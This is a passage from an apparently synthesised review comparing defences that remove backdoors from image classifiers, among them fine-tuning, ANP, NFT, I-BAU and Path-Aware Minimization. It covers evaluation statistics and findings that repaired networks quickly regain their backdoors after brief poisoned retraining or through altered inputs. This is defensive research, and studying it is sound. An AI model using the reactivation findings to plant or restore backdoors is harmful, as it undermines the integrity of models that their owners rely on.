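
The gains in overall accuracy also call for some caution, because further training can improve a weak network for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Song and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks started at 64% to 70% accuracy, while Abad and colleagues reached 76.87% with a healthy ResNet-18.

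### Fine-tuning or pruning?

Fine-tuning did better than ANP against BadNets on CIFAR-100, but worse against Input-Aware. Song and colleagues counted a repair only if it reduced the attack success rate to 10% or less. On their main networks, all from the ResNet family, fine-tuning did not meet this standard against Input-Aware on any of the three datasets. ANP met it on all three and slightly raised overall accuracy each time.

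The network's design also affects the ranking. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-19, fine-tuning did remove the Input-Aware backdoor, and accuracy rose by 4.59 points. D3 lowered accuracy by 7.72 points against BadNets on ResNet-18 but raised it by 0.92 points on VGG-19.

Fine-tuning's failure against Input-Aware is surprising because Wu and Wang had used it to reduce the same attack's success rate to 0.99% on CIFAR-10, with a fifth as many clean images and the same initial learning rate of 0.01. They trained for 2,000 steps, while Song and colleagues trained for about 1,000 and gradually lowered the learning rate, so Song and colleagues' networks probably stayed closer to the original weights. Wu and Wang's repair also lowered accuracy by 5.2 points.

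### Wrong, but not in the way the attacker wanted

A low attack success rate means only that the network rarely gives triggered images the attacker's label. It may still give them another wrong label, so Karim and colleagues measured how often repaired CIFAR-10 networks labeled triggered images correctly.

After NFT, a mask-tuning method, the network correctly classified 86.82% of images with the BadNets trigger, compared with 84.74% after ANP and 78.41% after I-BAU. For SIG, which uses a wave pattern as its trigger, the shares were 55.18%, 53.35% and 39.46%, even though the attack success rates were all about 1% or lower. After I-BAU, an attacker who only wanted the network to make a mistake would still succeed on about 60% of images with the SIG trigger.

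Some of those mistakes may not come from the backdoor, since the waves could also cause errors in a network that never had one. A fair test would compare repaired networks with ones that were never backdoored, using the same triggered images.

### What can 50 or 500 clean images show?

A defender can estimate clean accuracy on images held out from the repair. If the true accuracy is p and there are n held-out images, the standard error of the estimate is

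√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points with 50 images and 1.3 with 500. A range of two standard errors either side is about 82% to 98% with 50 images and 87% to 93% with 500.

Testing the network on the same images before and after repair gives a better estimate of the accuracy loss, because only images whose result changes affect the estimate. If the result changes for a share d of n images, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). With d at 6%, that is 3.5 percentage points for 50 images and 1.1 for 500. ANP lowered accuracy by an average of 1.47 points in Wu and Wang's tests. For a loss of that size to be twice the standard error, the defender would need about 1,100 held-out images, more than double the 500 Wu and Wang used for the repair.

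Defenders also can't use held-out images for the repair. If a defender has 500 images, holding out 100 leaves 400 for tuning and gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Holding out 250 lowers the standard error to 1.9 points but leaves only 250 for tuning.

Cross-validation lets the defender use all 500 images for both tuning and testing. The defender splits them into five groups and runs five trial repairs, each tuned on four groups and tested on the fifth. This measures how well the repair method works on average, but it doesn't test the final network, which is tuned on all 500 images.

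Checking individual classes is harder still. Even if a defender set aside 500 CIFAR-100 images for testing, each class would have only five. A 52-point drop in one class's accuracy would then mean about two or three more mistakes, and several of the other 99 classes could show a similar change by chance.

Testing on clean images also can't show whether a particular repair has failed. When Wu and Wang fine-tuned networks with the clean-label backdoor on 50 images at a learning rate of 0.02, the attack success rate averaged 22.71% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 43.19 points. By the same reasoning as for Blend, the trigger must have worked nearly every time in one run and rarely in the other four. Yet clean accuracy varied little across the runs, averaging 88.11% with a standard deviation of 1.76 points.

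Abad and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. A defender who repairs one network gets the result of a single run, which may be far from the published average.

### Choosing settings without the trigger

Most repair methods have a setting that controls how much they change the network, such as the number of training passes or the pruning threshold. Researchers often use triggered images to choose this setting.

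Song and colleagues did this openly. For each repair, they saved several versions of the network, such as nine stages of fine-tuning or eight ANP thresholds. They kept the versions with an attack success rate of 10% or less on triggered test images, then chose the most accurate of those. This selection suits their aim of showing that repairs can harm individual classes even when they look good by the usual measures. But their table reports what each method can achieve at its best available setting, which a defender would have to guess.

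Wu and Wang came closer to a defender's position by using the same ANP settings against all six attacks in their main test. They also varied α, which balances ordinary accuracy against resistance to perturbation, for BadNets, Blend and the clean-label attack. All three attacks' success rates stayed low until α passed about 0.5. This supports their advice to tune the method on a backdoor the defender plants, at least when the real attack resembles the planted one.

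Karim and colleagues tested nine combinations of the two constants that set NFT's layer limits against the LIRA attack on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate ranged from 1.53% to 5.23% and accuracy from 87.64% to 90.57%. The combination they adopted had the best score on both measures, and they reported the same two scores as NFT's result against LIRA in their main comparison. That result therefore somewhat favours NFT, although even the worst combination removed most of the backdoor.

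Abad and colleagues used the default settings in each defence's published code. They found that most developers had chosen these settings by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in a new situation. Using the defaults requires no trigger, but Abad and colleagues acknowledge that it probably made several defences look worse than they are.

### Why do two papers disagree about ANP?

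Wu and Wang report that ANP lowered accuracy by an average of 1.47 points, while Karim and colleagues report 5.94. Both tests used CIFAR-10 and 1% of the training data as the clean set, but they differed in several other ways.

The choice of attacks explains little of the gap. Wu and Wang tested six attacks, all of which are among the 14 that Karim and colleagues tested. The table compares results on the shared attacks. Each cell shows accuracy lost / attack success remaining.

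| Attack | ANP's own paper | NFT paper |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.5 points / 0.5% | 7.0 points / 4.9% |
| Blend | 1.4 points / 0.5% | 6.5 points / 4.8% |
| Input-Aware, one target | 1.3 points / 0.9% | 3.9 points / 4.7% |
| Input-Aware, all-to-all | 1.3 points / 0.9% | 4.3 points / 4.3% |
| Clean-label | 1.1 points / 4.0% | 5.4 points / 0.8% |
| SIG | 0.2 points / 0.3% | 6.7 points / 1.0% |

On these six alone, ANP still lost an average of 5.6 points in the NFT paper.

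The poison rate is another possible explanation. Karim and colleagues used 10% and say that ANP works well at lower rates, such as 5%, but gets worse at high ones. Wu and Wang used 5% for BadNets and Blend. For SIG and the clean-label attack, they poisoned 80% of the target class, which is 8% of the whole training set. For these two attacks, a 10% rate would mean poisoning every image in the target class. That may be why Karim and colleagues' SIG network had only 88.64% accuracy before repair, five points lower than Wu and Wang's.

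The poison rate can't explain everything, though, because ANP also lowered accuracy by 2.93 points on a CIFAR-10 network that Karim and colleagues trained without poisoned data. That is twice Wu and Wang's average loss for backdoored networks. In Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, with a 10% poison rate, ANP lowered accuracy by 1.20 points against BadNets and raised it slightly against the other two attacks. However, Song and colleagues had five times as many clean images and used triggered images to choose the threshold.

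A stricter pruning threshold would lower accuracy, but it should also remove more of the backdoor. In the NFT paper, ANP did worse on both measures for five of the six shared attacks, so the threshold alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The rest may come from how each team trained its networks or ran ANP. Developers also usually know their own method best and have more reason to tune it carefully than a rival's.

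FT-SAM has the same problem as ANP. It lost an average of 2.1 points with 500 images in its developers' tests, and 4.26 in the NFT paper. When two methods come from different papers, a difference of three or four points between them may be due more to the experiments than to the methods.

### Default settings on a larger dataset

The disagreement is much larger on ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers and tested representative defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They completed about 2,800 runs, using four network designs and five attacks.

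NAD kept accuracy above 90% on MNIST. Healthy CIFAR-100 networks averaged about 80% before any defence, 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU. On ImageNet-1K, undefended networks scored between 58% and 82%, depending on their design. Accuracy there was 0.1% with NAD, equivalent to guessing among the 1,000 classes, and 1% to 2% with I-BAU. It was 12% to 15% with Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to a small part of the network during training and then replaces that part.

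The attack success rate is a poor guide to networks this badly damaged. I-BAU's average was below 5% at every poison rate, which looks like an excellent repair if you ignore accuracy. If a ruined network gives every image the same label, its attack success rate is 100% when that label is the target and 0% otherwise. NAD's averages, which were between 43% and 50%, could come from a mixture of these two cases, so they don't show that half of the backdoor survived.

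I-BAU may still work on large datasets despite these results. Karim and colleagues tested it on ImageNet against 11 attacks and found an average loss of 7.41 points. On CIFAR-100, Song and colleagues found losses of 0.69 to 4.60 points with ResNet-18. They saved the network after different numbers of rounds and could choose a version from before I-BAU did much damage, whereas Abad and colleagues ran the default procedure.

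A defender would notice a collapse to 1% accuracy even with 50 clean images, and could try again with gentler settings.

### Can a repaired network regain its backdoor?

Even an accurate attack success rate describes a network only at the time of the test. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired image classifiers with several methods, including ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST, then trained them briefly on data that included a few triggered images with the attacker's label. The backdoor quickly returned after every repair, but healthy networks did not learn it from the same training. Fu and Gao's repaired LoRA adapter also relearned its backdoor faster than a clean model.

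This matters most to owners who will keep fine-tuning a repaired network with data they can't fully check. Min and colleagues also found that specially altered inputs could reactivate a backdoor without changing the weights, though less reliably when the attacker had prepared for a different repair method.

One repair, "exact purification", held up well. The defender fine-tunes the network on correctly labeled images that contain the real trigger. This requires knowing the trigger, so the method serves only as a benchmark.

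To find out why exact purification lasted, Min and colleagues tested networks on the straight line between the backdoored weights and the repaired ones, much as Wei and colleagues did for fine-tuning. At one point in the half of the line nearer the backdoored network, the attack success rate was already above 20% with most methods, but still 2% or less with exact purification. With exact purification, the rate rose only when the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. They conclude that the other repairs stop too close to the backdoored network, where a little training can bring the backdoor back.

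Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to move the network further away. It uses a trigger-reconstruction method to create substitute triggered images, gives them their correct labels and adds them to the clean set. Each update then has three steps:

1. Start from the current weights W and move temporarily towards the backdoored weights W₀ by a distance ρ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there.
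3. Return to W and apply that gradient.

In symbols, PAM minimises

L(W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖)

PAM moves the model towards the known backdoored weights, where the trigger is more likely to work and the substitute images can produce a larger correction. FT-SAM instead moves the model in whichever direction raises the loss on clean images.

The next table shows averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets, with 5% of the training data poisoned. "Retrained" marks results after the brief training on poisoned data.

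| Dataset | PAM: accuracy lost | PAM: attack success | PAM: attack success, retrained | Exact purification: accuracy lost | Exact purification: attack success, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.89 points | 2.24% | 4.55% | 1.05 points | 2.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.27 points | 0.21% | 0.95% | 2.05 points | 0.50% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4.87 points | 1.56% | 7.48% | 2.35 points | 0.88% |

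PAM came fairly close to exact purification on the first two datasets. Min and colleagues describe its accuracy loss as around 2%, which fits the results on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny-ImageNet. PAM also protected less well against SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet, where the attack's success rate rose from 4.47% to 14.26% after retraining.

A defender also has to choose PAM's distance ρ without knowing the trigger. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blend and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and the clean-label attack. They found that results changed little once ρ was above 0.3, and suggested choosing a value that keeps clean accuracy above a threshold such as 92%. With 500 held-out images, the standard error at that accuracy is 1.2 points, so the defender could easily choose a value somewhat too high or too low.
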